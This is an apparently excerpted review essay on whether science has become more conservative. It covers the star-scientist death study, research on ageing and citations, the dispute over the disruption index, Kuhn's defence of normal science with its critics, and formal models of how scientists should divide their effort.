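The researchers started with 12,935 elite academic life scientists, chosen for achievements such as heavy funding, many citations or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

The researchers defined a star's subfields by taking each paper from the star's laboratory in the five years before the death and using an algorithm to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject headings. For example, a 1998 paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, led to a subfield of 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields.

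A subfield may grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a death, so the researchers compared the subfields of stars who had died with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive. They matched papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths until the deaths. Both were shrinking by then, so an "increase" after a death generally means a slower decline than in the comparison group.

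Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by other scientists rose by 8.6%. The other scientists had written about 89% of the papers, so their rise outweighed the co-authors' fall. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, co-authors would write 8.7 instead of 11, and other scientists 96.7 instead of 89. The overall rise of about 5% could be due to chance, but the shift from co-authors to other scientists is statistically clear.

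The additional papers were also unusually influential:

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the bottom three quarters are too small to distinguish from chance.

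Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on its central questions but used newer ideas, often from elsewhere. Papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield increased by 14%, while those that cited some did not increase. The newcomers' papers did not score as especially disruptive, so they seem to have brought new ideas into these subfields without overturning them.

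### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of the stars could have kept outsiders away by turning down their grant proposals or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure itself deterred outsiders. In support of this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars and by only 4% after the deaths of the others.

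The evidence that stars don't openly obstruct outsiders is good but incomplete, because stars can write anonymous reviews without editing a journal or joining a panel. Stars can also deter outsiders without intimidating them. An outsider might sensibly choose a different problem because they expect a brilliant and well-funded rival to reach the best results first.

After a star scientist dies, close colleagues may continue to keep outsiders away. In the subfields of the more highly cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on NIH panels, but showed no sign of rising in the small minority where more had served. The rise was also smaller where collaborators had written more editorials, and where researchers mostly worked with one another. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because many of the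 differences could be due to chance and stars with powerful collaborators may have worked in different kinds of subfield.

It isn't clear that science as a whole gained from the newcomers' arrival. They published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They left this out of the published abstract and declined to draw policy conclusions. They note that gatekeeping may help a young field agree on its methods, and that the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks early on.

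The study also gives less support to Planck's remark about generations than its title suggests. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect for older stars was small and imprecisely estimated. A scientist's standing, rather than age, seems to have kept outsiders away.

### Whether scientists' ideas age with them

In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published "Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation" in *Science*. They studied 12.5 million scientists who had each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to Steimer (2026) in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. They measured each scientist's academic age from the year of their first publication.

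The average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month with each year of their career. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before the scientist's first publication. Cui and colleagues call this attachment to early influences the "nostalgia effect".

Scientists cite older work as they age, but the effect is modest. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) found that, in an earlier sample of 1.1 million scientists, the average age of references rose from eight years to twelve over a 40-year career. It would have risen to 48 years if scientists had stopped reading new work at the start of their careers, so most evidently keep up with much of the new literature.

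Older scientists also produced more novel papers, meaning papers that cited unusual combinations of earlier work, but fewer disruptive ones. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in every field. Whether scientists become more conservative with age therefore depends on the measure. They become bolder when judged by new combinations, the standard Foster and colleagues used for chemists.

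Older reviewers may steer authors towards older references. The researchers found signs of this when they compared preprints with the published versions. Evans goes further and says that older scientists "actively fight" new ideas. The evidence for this in the 2022 preprint is that scientists increasingly contrast their work with other people's as they age, disproportionately with the work of younger scientists. But the software that classified these citations counted any "contrast or compare" citation as criticism, and many comparisons are not hostile.

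Until 1994, US universities could require professors to retire at 70. The most contested claim, made in the *Science* article, is that ending this rule caused American scientists to cite older literature. The article bases this on a comparison of American and British papers. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. They extended the comparison and found that references had been getting older in both countries long before 1994, with no visible break afterwards. In the Web of Science, a large citation database, the average age of references between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years for American papers and 9.9 for British ones. France, Germany and Switzerland still have mandatory retirement for professors, yet none has a larger share of disruptive papers than the United States.

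These objections seriously weaken the claim about retirement, but they do not affect the finding that individual scientists cite older work as they age. The decline in disruption is harder to interpret because it depends on an index whose meaning is disputed. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examines the ageing result with other citation measures and calls for a wider re-evaluation of earlier evidence about what drives innovation.

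### Whether science is becoming less disruptive

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the same index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In 2023, they reported in *Nature* that both had become less disruptive over the decades. More than 300 media outlets covered the study, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline in disruptiveness to gaps in the data. If a database lists no sources for a paper, no later paper can appear to cite both the paper and its sources, so a single citation gives it the maximum disruption score of 1. The original analysis included 972,161 papers with this score, about 4% of its main sample, but a bug in the charting software hid them from a graph of the scores.

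Most papers with the maximum score may have it only because their records are incomplete. In a similar database, 97% of such papers had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 maximum-score papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did cite earlier work.

Better records can create an apparent decline in disruption. Suppose 10% of papers from 1950 are missing their references in the database and so score 1, while the rest average 0.02. The overall average is then 0.118. If only 2% of papers from 2010 are missing their references, the average falls to about 0.04, even though the other papers still average 0.02. In the real data, when Holst and colleagues removed the papers and patents with the maximum score, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

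In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) accept the charting error but reject the critics' conclusion. They found that a fifth of the items they could identify in the critics' database were not research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references to record. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which the original study used, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

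Park and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the critics' preferred database, excluding every paper without references, and average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical adjustment to the original data, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082.

Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a large decline. A fall of 0.082 is only about 4% of the index's range, but most scores are so close together that a rise of this size would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile. Park and colleagues compare the decline to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. This comparison makes the decline sound dramatic, but it also shows how little the index separates Nobel-winning research from ordinary work.

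*Nature* published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to state that data artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still says that almost all the reported decline disappears once the errors are corrected. It adds that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that growth in citations also distorts the measured trend in disruption. A paper with 40 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of its sources than a paper with ten, which tends to lower its disruption score even if it is just as original. A 2024 preprint of the same article describes a reanalysis of patent data by Macher and colleagues, who restored missing citations and found that disruption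 had risen in several fields of technology.

Those who think the decline is real reply that more than 100 studies have now documented it. These studies are weaker evidence if many of them share an index and a few databases, just as confirmations of claims about drugs and genes were weaker when they came from overlapping teams. Studies that don't use citations are a better check, but some of them measure different things, such as how often companies displace their rivals.

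Average disruption scores have probably fallen somewhat, though nobody has established by how much. Even a large fall would not show that there are fewer breakthroughs. If a field still produces 100 breakthroughs a year after its annual output grows from 100,000 papers to a million, their share of papers falls by 90%.

### What institutions could change

The star-death study is the best evidence here that influential scientists affect which problems others choose, because it doesn't depend on the disruption index and scientists rarely control the timing of their deaths. It is also fairly encouraging about human judgement, because the newcomers who wrote the highly cited papers were already working scientists and were willing to bring in new ideas once a leader had died.

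How long scientists hold influence depends partly on rules that institutions can change. In *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023) studied American chemistry professors over a 50-year period and found that the profession had aged mainly because universities hired more slowly and professors retired later. Universities could therefore make a field younger by hiring more, without forcing anyone out.

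Mandatory retirement would be a poor way to open up subfields like those in the star-death study, since 85% of the stars died before age 70. Measures aimed at influence instead of age look more promising. Funders could reserve some grants for newcomers to a subfield, or limit how many close collaborators serve on the panels that review its proposals. The *Science* article recommends more independent support for young scientists and fewer barriers to moving between institutions. In the 2022 preprint, scientists who had younger co-authors, moved institution or changed topic cited newer work than their peers. But scientists who make such changes may already be more open to new ideas, so funders should test these measures before relying on them.

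## Kuhn's defence of incremental research

Most of the studies so far treat caution as a drawback. Thomas Kuhn argued that it also contributes to the discoveries that overturn a field, because they depend on the patient work that came before them. He made this argument in "The Essential Tension", a lecture at a 1959 University of Utah conference on scientific talent, where psychologists were praising divergent thinking, the ability to go off in unconventional directions. As Kindi recounts in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, Kuhn replied that science depends equally on convergent thinking, which builds on what a field already agrees about. He said that only research "firmly rooted in the contemporary scientific tradition" was likely to break that tradition and start a new one.

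Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), called this convergent work normal science. It consists of solving puzzles within a paradigm, which here means roughly the theory, methods and model solutions that a field shares. His argument has three steps:

1. Shared commitments make detailed work possible. Scientists who agree on the basics can stop arguing about them, build specialised equipment and measure things that would otherwise seem too dull to measure.
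2. Detailed work exposes anomalies. An anomaly is a result that violates expectations, so only someone who expects something fairly exact can notice one.
3. Anomalies that resist prepared minds lead to revolutions. Most anomalies yield to further work. When one keeps defeating the people best equipped to explain it, they lose confidence in the theory and start to take alternatives seriously.

### How believers in phlogiston undermined it

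In the mid-eighteenth century, most chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Black, Henry Cavendish, Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele all accepted this theory and often used it to plan their experiments on gases. Scheele first made oxygen in experiments meant to take the phlogiston out of heat.

The theory explained why wood gets lighter when it burns, but some metals get heavier when roasted. Chemists had known this for centuries, and a few in the seventeenth century had concluded that the metal takes something from the air. Most saw no problem, reasoning that if a reaction could change a metal's colour and volume, it could presumably change its weight too.

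Normal science turned this oddity into an anomaly. As chemists began to use the balance routinely and learned to capture the gases that reactions gave off, they found more and more cases of weight gain. Newton's theory of gravity also led them to take extra weight as extra matter. They could still repair the phlogiston theory, for instance by giving phlogiston negative weight, but by the early 1770s it had almost as many versions as there were chemists studying gases.

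In late 1772 Antoine Lavoisier wrote in a sealed note that he believed burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. Two years later Priestley collected a gas by heating red oxide of mercury, and eventually decided it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier studied the same gas and by 1777 had concluded that it was a distinct substance and one of the two main components of air, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

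The story fits Kuhn's three steps, but it also shows shared commitments hindering discovery. Both men checked the gas with a standard test of air quality, mixing two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume. The new gas left nearly the same, so both took it for a kind of ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained.

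Kuhn was well aware of this problem. He describes an experiment in which people glimpsed playing cards, some of them printed in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At first they nearly always saw ordinary cards. Even at 40 times the average exposure needed to recognise a normal card, more than 10% of the odd ones still went unidentified. Someone who had never seen a pack of cards might well have described the red six correctly, but would not have known it was strange.

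Kuhn also thought that some resistance to anomalies was useful. For 60 years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was right and that mathematicians had misapplied it. Keeping the existing theory worked in this case but failed with phlogiston, and it is far from obvious how anyone could have told the two cases apart in advance.

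### Why this does not defend every safe project

Kuhn's argument defends a community's commitment to a framework. Kindi stresses that, for Kuhn, creativity belongs more to the community than to the individual, although he did want each scientist to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. Defending the community's commitment doesn't show that every safe project contributes. A chemist who weighed roasted metals on a better balance could have exposed a problem for the phlogiston theory by detecting their gain in weight. A chemist whose balance was too crude to detect the gain could not have, though the project was just as safe. The argument also doesn't establish how many scientists should do such work. If ten careful laboratories are enough to expose an anomaly, the hundredth may add very little.

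The second step works only if scientists report their anomalies. Kuhn observes that when a puzzle goes unsolved, colleagues blame the scientist and not the theory. This gives scientists a good reason not to publish awkward results, and many failed projects do go unpublished. A field where this happens could do a great deal of careful normal science and learn much less from it than Kuhn supposed.

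### Popper and Feyerabend

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by bold conjecture and criticism, replied to Kuhn in "Normal Science and its Dangers". The essay appeared in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Imre Lakatos and Alan Musgrave. Popper accepted that normal science exists and thanked Kuhn for opening his eyes to it. But he pitied the normal scientist, who in his view had learned to apply a technique without asking why it works. He thought science would be in danger if such scientists became the norm.

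Popper partly agreed with Kuhn. He also wanted some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. But he objected to a single dogma ruling a field for long periods, and he doubted that science usually worked this way. He pointed out that at least three major theories of matter had competed since antiquity, and that the argument between them had been fruitful.

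L. Pearce Williams, a historian writing in the same volume, thought neither man had enough evidence about what scientists actually do. Michael Faraday's papers on electricity from the 1830s look like steady puzzle-solving, yet his diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821. The more recent studies that count chemical links or journal pairs have the same problem, because they rely only on published papers.

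In *Consolations for the Specialist*, from the same volume, Feyerabend joked that everything Kuhn wrote about normal scientists is equally true of safebreakers, who solve puzzles with special tools and blame themselves when they fail. He argued that solving puzzles is worthwhile only if it serves some further aim, so Kuhn had to show that normal science serves a better one than safebreaking does.

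Feyerabend agreed with Kuhn that scientists should stick with a promising theory despite evidence against it, because theories can improve and experiments can be wrong. He called this "tenacity". But by Kuhn's own account, every theory always faces anomalies, and scientists give up a theory only when they have another to replace it. Feyerabend therefore saw no reason to wait for a crisis before developing rivals, which also make a theory's anomalies easier to see. In nineteenth-century physics, mechanics, the theory of heat and electromagnetism rested on incompatible ideas, and he credited the conflict between them with producing relativity and quantum theory. He thought scientists persist with theories and invent alternatives at the same time, whereas Kuhn thought they alternate between the two.

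Kuhn's partial answer is that the seventeenth-century chemists who thought that burning bodies absorb air were largely ignored because their idea addressed no problem that others recognised. If a few chemists had kept working on it, they might have seen the importance of weight gain decades earlier, or they might have had little to do until somebody learned to capture gases. Still, Feyerabend seems to be right about the main point, since a community can persist with a theory without every member doing so. Researchers have used formal models to study how many members should work on rival theories.

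### Whether modern institutions have broken the third step

Scientists who recognise an anomaly also need the freedom to pursue it. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) argues that three changes have eroded that freedom. In the mid-nineteenth century, professionals whose living depended on their colleagues' opinion of them began to replace gentleman amateurs. After the Second World War, governments came to fund specific projects that panels of scientists had approved. Then research moved into large teams, in which junior scientists work on the ideas of whoever brings in the grants.

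The change in funding matters most for Kuhn's argument. Earlier professional scientists had to impress their colleagues with results but could get them however they liked, whereas their successors must persuade a funding panel before starting the work. Stanford suggests that Kuhn's picture of normal science fits postwar, grant-funded physics better than science throughout its history.

He supports this with figures from the NIH. The median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 received more than half of competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. These figures show that young scientists had less control over their research, but not that the research became more conventional. Longer training would produce similar figures, and the research on ageing found that older scientists combine earlier work in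 more unusual ways, even if their papers are less disruptive.

Stanford also cites an experiment from 2000 in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. This is better evidence of bias, because a treatment's implausibility is no reason to think less of the study, even if it is a good reason to want more proof before believing in the treatment.

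Some philosophers reply that today's scientific communities are larger and better connected, so they should be better at finding alternatives. Stanford concludes that they are better at testing and applying theories but worse at thinking up fundamentally new ones. If so, Kuhn's first two steps work better than before and the third works less well. Nobody can count the theories that scientists failed to think of, so his conclusion remains a judgement about incentives. *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research* (Bedessem, 2019) distinguishes conservatism caused by outside pressures from conservatism inherent in research. The conservatism of Kuhn's normal science is largely inherent, so new funding rules would not remove it.

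Stanford would spread public money across more funding methods, including prizes and grants to people instead of projects. He admits that this would pay for more research that achieves nothing, and that the change is less worthwhile if today's theories are roughly true.

Kuhn's argument answers the complaint that most research is incremental. He would expect a healthy field to look much like biomedical chemistry, where about six in seven published links are repeats, though an unhealthy field might look the same. His argument does much less to justify the neglect of many human genes. Biologists can share a theory of how genes work without returning to the same 2,000, and they are unlikely to notice an anomaly in a gene that nobody studies. Nor does the argument excuse a field that rejects rival theories after its own predictions have repeatedly failed.

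### What citations add

In a 2013 paper in *Science*, Brian Uzzi and colleagues tested an idea close to Kuhn's on 17.9 million papers. They used their scores for pairs of cited journals to rate each paper's conventionality and novelty separately. For this test, they counted a paper as conventional if its median score was higher than that of most papers, and as a "hit" if it was in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

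| Reference list | Share of papers that became hits |
|---|---|
| Conventional, with some unusual pairs | 9.1% |
| Conventional, without unusual pairs | 5.8% |
| Less conventional, with some unusual pairs | 5.3% |
| Less conventional, without unusual pairs | 2% |

Papers that combined the two qualities became hits nearly twice as often as the average paper. This fits Kuhn's essential tension, as does the chemical-link study by Foster and colleagues, but it doesn't quite test the idea. Kuhn was explaining where discoveries come from, while citations reflect what other scientists found useful. A paper rooted in an established field has many potential readers, whatever its merits. A paper can also report an anomaly without drawing on unusual sources. A chemist who reported that metals gain weight when heated, for example, might cite only the usual chemistry journals.

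In a 2017 paper in *Research Policy*, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan used a stricter definition of novelty. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common. Among articles published in 2001, the highly novel ones were more likely to end up in the most-cited 1%, but less likely to be highly cited in their first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, and they appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected.

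The two results are compatible, partly because a pair can be rare without being new and partly because the studies counted citations over different periods. Suppose a conventional paper gets eight citations a year, while a highly novel one gets two a year for six years and 15 a year after that. After eight years the conventional paper leads by 64 citations to 42, but after 15 years the novel one leads by 147 to 120. A paper can also do well on both measures if it combines a few unprecedented pairs with many ordinary ones. This is probably because a familiar setting helps readers see the point of a new idea quickly, while ideas without one take longer to be recognised. A hiring committee that looks at three years of citations will therefore tend to undervalue the most novel work, and Kuhn's argument does not justify doing so.

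### Telling a productive tradition from a stagnant one

Citations are a poor guide to whether a tradition is still productive, because scientists in a stagnant field go on citing one another. Lakatos proposed a better sign in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. A research programme is progressing if the changes its supporters make lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures. Kuhn notes that by the sixteenth century, earth-centred astronomy was growing in complexity much faster than in accuracy.

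The amyloid hypothesis faces a test of this kind. Researchers who say the antibodies failed because patients received them too late are predicting that earlier treatment will work, and the trial in people without symptoms can check this. Success would count strongly in the programme's favour. If the trial fails and supporters of the hypothesis turn to yet another explanation, the case that the programme is stagnating becomes much stronger.

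It would help if scientists across a field registered their predictions before seeing the results. In a productive tradition, the predictions should become more exact over time, and scientists should follow up failures that other laboratories can reproduce. If failures go unreported, or scientists make a separate excuse for each one, the field is no longer doing what Kuhn valued in normal science.

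Funders could also run an experiment. They could take similar laboratories in one field, choose half of them by lottery, and free those from project review for ten years. If surprising findings that others could replicate were no more common in the freed laboratories than in the rest, the field's caution would look like a sensible use of effort. If they were much more common, Stanford's explanation would look better. The funders would have to wait well beyond the ten years to judge the results, because the most novel work takes longest to gain recognition.

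## Models of how scientists should divide their effort

Feyerabend's criticism of Kuhn implies that a scientific community can persist with a theory while some of its members work on alternatives. Philosophers and economists have used mathematical models and simulations to study how many should do so. These models show which assumptions an argument about caution depends on, but they can't show how scientists actually behave.

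### Backing the less likely method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray images or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly uses them. But if the structure can be found only by building models, they never find it. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the idea. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if the evidence was against them at the time.

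Suppose there are 20 chemists. If *n* of them use X-rays, that method succeeds with probability 0.8*n*/(*n* + 5). If *n* of them build models, that method succeeds with probability 0.4*n*/(*n* + 5). The methods succeed or fail independently. (Kitcher simplifies his own algebra by assuming that they can't both succeed.)

| Using X-rays | Building models | X-rays succeed | Models succeed | At least one succeeds |
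|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 64% | 0% | 64% |
| 19 | 1 | 63% | 7% | 66% |
| 15 | 5 | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| 10 | 10 | 53% | 27% | 66% |

The 15–5 split is the best possible. The twentieth chemist to use X-rays raises that method's chance of success by less than one percentage point, whereas the first to build models gives that method a 7% chance.

Ambition can produce this split without anyone planning it. Suppose each successful method brings a prize, which is equally likely to go to anyone who used it. With a 15–5 split, 15 people share a 60% chance and five share a 20% chance, so everyone has a 4% chance of a prize and would lower that chance by switching. A group of chemists who want the prize succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 64% for a group who want only to use the best method.

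Risk aversion removes much of this benefit. If chemists value a prize for model-building at half its worth, perhaps because they can't risk a long run of failures, all but one of them will use X-rays. The chance of success then falls to about 66%.

Whether self-interest produces exactly the best split depends on the formula for each method's chance of success. In another of Kitcher's formulas, a method with *n* scientists succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). If *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, *k* is 0.5 and the methods can't both succeed, the best split is 11 scientists on X-rays and 9 on models, but self-interest leads to 14 and 6. This lowers the community's chance of success only from 89% to 88%.

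Self-interest can lead to a much worse division of effort when a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose eight chemists are enough to give X-rays their full 50% chance of success, or model-building its full 40%, and again only one method can work. An 11–9 split would give the community a 90% chance of success. But under Kitcher's formula for such cases, the first few people on a method achieve little. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize, and one who left to build models would have only 1.7%, so nobody leaves and the community's chance stays at 50%. Two who left together would have 3.1% each, so Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads who can move several people at once may make a field more flexible.

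Kitcher also considers two rival theories, one of which is true. In this case, the community should hedge only if the evidence does not strongly favour either theory. Suppose that putting everyone on the true theory is worth 1, putting everyone on the false one is worth −1, and dividing the community is worth 0.25 on average. If the evidence favours one theory by 51% to 49%, backing it alone is worth only 0.02 on average, so the community should divide. At 80% to 20%, backing the favourite alone is worth 0.6, so everyone should work on it. Dividing is the better choice until the favourite's probability reaches about 62%.

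Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a related case for crediting whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that this custom allocates effort well when a second success adds little to the first, as when two teams find the same structure. But in *Herding and the quest for credit* he accepts that if scientists are biased towards one programme, the system can only slow the herding.

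These defences of ambition also assume that scientists know how many colleagues are working on each method and how its chances depend on that number. *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010), by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, questions both assumptions, and relaxing either one changes the results considerably. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) adds that the argument assumes published findings hold up, although rewarding only the first discoverer discourages others from checking them. The case for having a minority work on the method less likely to succeed survives many changes to the formulas, as long as each extra person on the favoured method adds less than the last, but the claim that ambition will supply this minority is much less secure.

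### How quickly news should spread

A useful minority can also disappear because scientists hear about one another's results too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in 2010 with the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which had supporters long before Marshall and Warren. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up on the idea. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show these bacteria well. The danger is real, though some scholars doubt that his study had so much influence.

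In Zollman's simulation, each scientist uses whichever of two methods currently looks better, then learns from their own results and those of certain colleagues. Nobody tries the method that looks worse just to learn about it. The methods work 50% and 49.9% of the time, and each experiment consists of 1,000 trials. If a scientist runs one experiment on each method, the worse method comes out ahead about 47% of the time.

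When everyone hears every result, a run of unlucky results can turn the whole group against the better method, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. This failure differs from an informational cascade because the scientists share their evidence. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two others were more likely to settle on the better method.

Stubbornness can also protect a group from giving up too early. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong initial opinions, the fully connected group became the most reliable. But stubborn scientists who heard from few colleagues often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman therefore recommends "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for scientists to test the alternatives and then ends.

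*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the benefit of limiting communication depends on the model's settings and appears mainly when the problem is very hard, for example because the methods are almost equally good. The broader idea of transient diversity, that groups benefit from considering several solutions for longer, is more robust. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that noisy communication, sparse networks and people's reluctance to change their minds can all help groups in this way. A funder worried that scientists will agree too soon would do better to pay for a second approach than to discourage them from sharing results.

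### Why too few scientists explore

Zollman's model assumes that scientists are short-sighted, but far-sighted scientists may also explore too little. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) used simulations to challenge the view that science works best when scientists are left alone. O'Connor (2017) describes the underlying problem as free-riding, since each scientist would prefer that others run the risky experiments. Suppose a scientist gives up 3 units of output to run an exploratory experiment, and the resulting information is worth 1 unit to each of ten scientists, including the one who ran it. The group gains a net 7 units, but the explorer loses a net 2, so nobody runs the experiment. Unlike the problem in Gross and Bergstrom's model, this can happen even if nothing about effort or risk is hidden.

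*Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) shows that scientists can explore too little even if they don't mind risk and want only to do valuable work. In the model, scientists choose projects one after another, and each knows how every earlier project turned out. They can extend an existing field or start a new one. A successful project makes similar projects look promising, so each scientist extends the best existing field as long as it still looks worthwhile.

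A simplified example shows how scientists can produce less in total when each picks the project with the best expected result. Suppose projects in an existing field are worth 1 unit each. A new field has a 10% chance of yielding projects worth 5 units each, and otherwise its projects are worth nothing. The first scientist to try the new field can expect only 0.5 units, so if ten scientists choose in turn, they all stay in the existing field and produce 10 units. If the first had tried the new field, the other nine could have joined it if it succeeded and stayed in the old one if it failed. They would have averaged 1.4 units each, bringing the expected total for all ten to 13.1.

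The scientists who stay put are conservative but not risk-averse. The new field is valuable to the community because it is risky. If its projects were certain to be worth 0.5, it would help nobody, because later scientists would never follow it up. New fields also tend to open several lines of work, so scientists can turn to another if one disappoints.

Mandler considers several remedies, including secrecy. A scientist who can keep a new field private for three projects expects 3.3 units from exploring, compared with 3 from staying, and so has a reason to explore.

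Rewarding citations can also encourage scientists to start new fields, but this works only sometimes. If the old field has two equally attractive lines of work, a scientist who extends one can expect citations from about half of those who come later. Someone who starts a new field could be cited by all of them, but only in the 10% of cases where the field succeeds. With more than ten lines of work in every field, starting a new one brings more citations on average, and scientists may then start too many. Mandler also notes that the first paper in a new field cites no earlier work in it, so a referee who wants citations has no reason to accept it.

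Isolation between research communities can also help. By the late 1960s, most particle physicists had abandoned quantum field theory for the bootstrap model, a fashionable alternative centred on the west coast of the United States, but a group in the Soviet Union kept working on the kind of field theory that later became part of the standard model. In Mandler's model, when isolated countries begin to share all their results, the number of new fields they start never rises at first and sometimes falls.

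Mandler assumes an ample supply of new fields that all look equally good in advance. If only one new field in 50 succeeded in the example above, exploring would lower the expected total from 10 units to 9.8. The size of the problem depends on how often new directions succeed, which nobody has measured for chemists' untried pairs of molecules. But the basic conclusion, that explorers bear the burden while others share the benefits, doesn't depend on the details of either model. It gives funders a reason to subsidise exploration even where scientists' choices are sensible.

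### Mavericks and followers

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represent a research topic as a landscape and compare different kinds of scientists exploring it. Each point is an approach to the topic, defined by its question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The point's height represents the importance of what the approach would reveal. Scientists start in low areas and learn the terrain only by exploring it or watching others.

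In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, some scientists ignore their colleagues and look for better approaches by trial and error. "Followers" favour approaches that others have already tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. A community of followers did worse than a community of independent scientists, and a community of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a community of followers also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon conclude that a mixture of followers and mavericks is ideal in many areas of research.

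Two critiques in 2015 weakened these conclusions. J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found errors in the work behind them, including one in how the program implemented the followers' rule. They showed that deliberately seeking untried approaches is not necessarily the best strategy, and that learning from others may not help much on more complicated landscapes.

Johanna Thoma objected that the original model implausibly made it best for everyone to be a maverick. In Thoma's version, a mixture of scientists who explore new areas and scientists who build on existing work does better, provided that they know something about work unlike their own and can move towards it. In practice, scientists face a pivot penalty when they change topic, and a community whose members can't easily move gains less from having some who explore new areas.

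Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the landscape model and found that diversity and learning from others help only when problems are hard enough. The maverick model therefore does not prove that scientists should avoid popular topics. The case for a mixture is stronger, but it depends on how hard the problem is and how freely scientists can move.

### Choosing experiments at random

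Scientists could also explore by ignoring their theories when they choose experiments. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of five or ten scientists studying an artificial world in which every observation has 20 or 100 properties, some of them related. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the observation from them.

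Some scientists tried to confirm their theory by experimenting close to earlier observations that it explained well. Others experimented close to observations that their theory explained badly, or to observations on which two scientists' theories differed. The rest looked for observations unlike any they had made before, or chose experiments at random.

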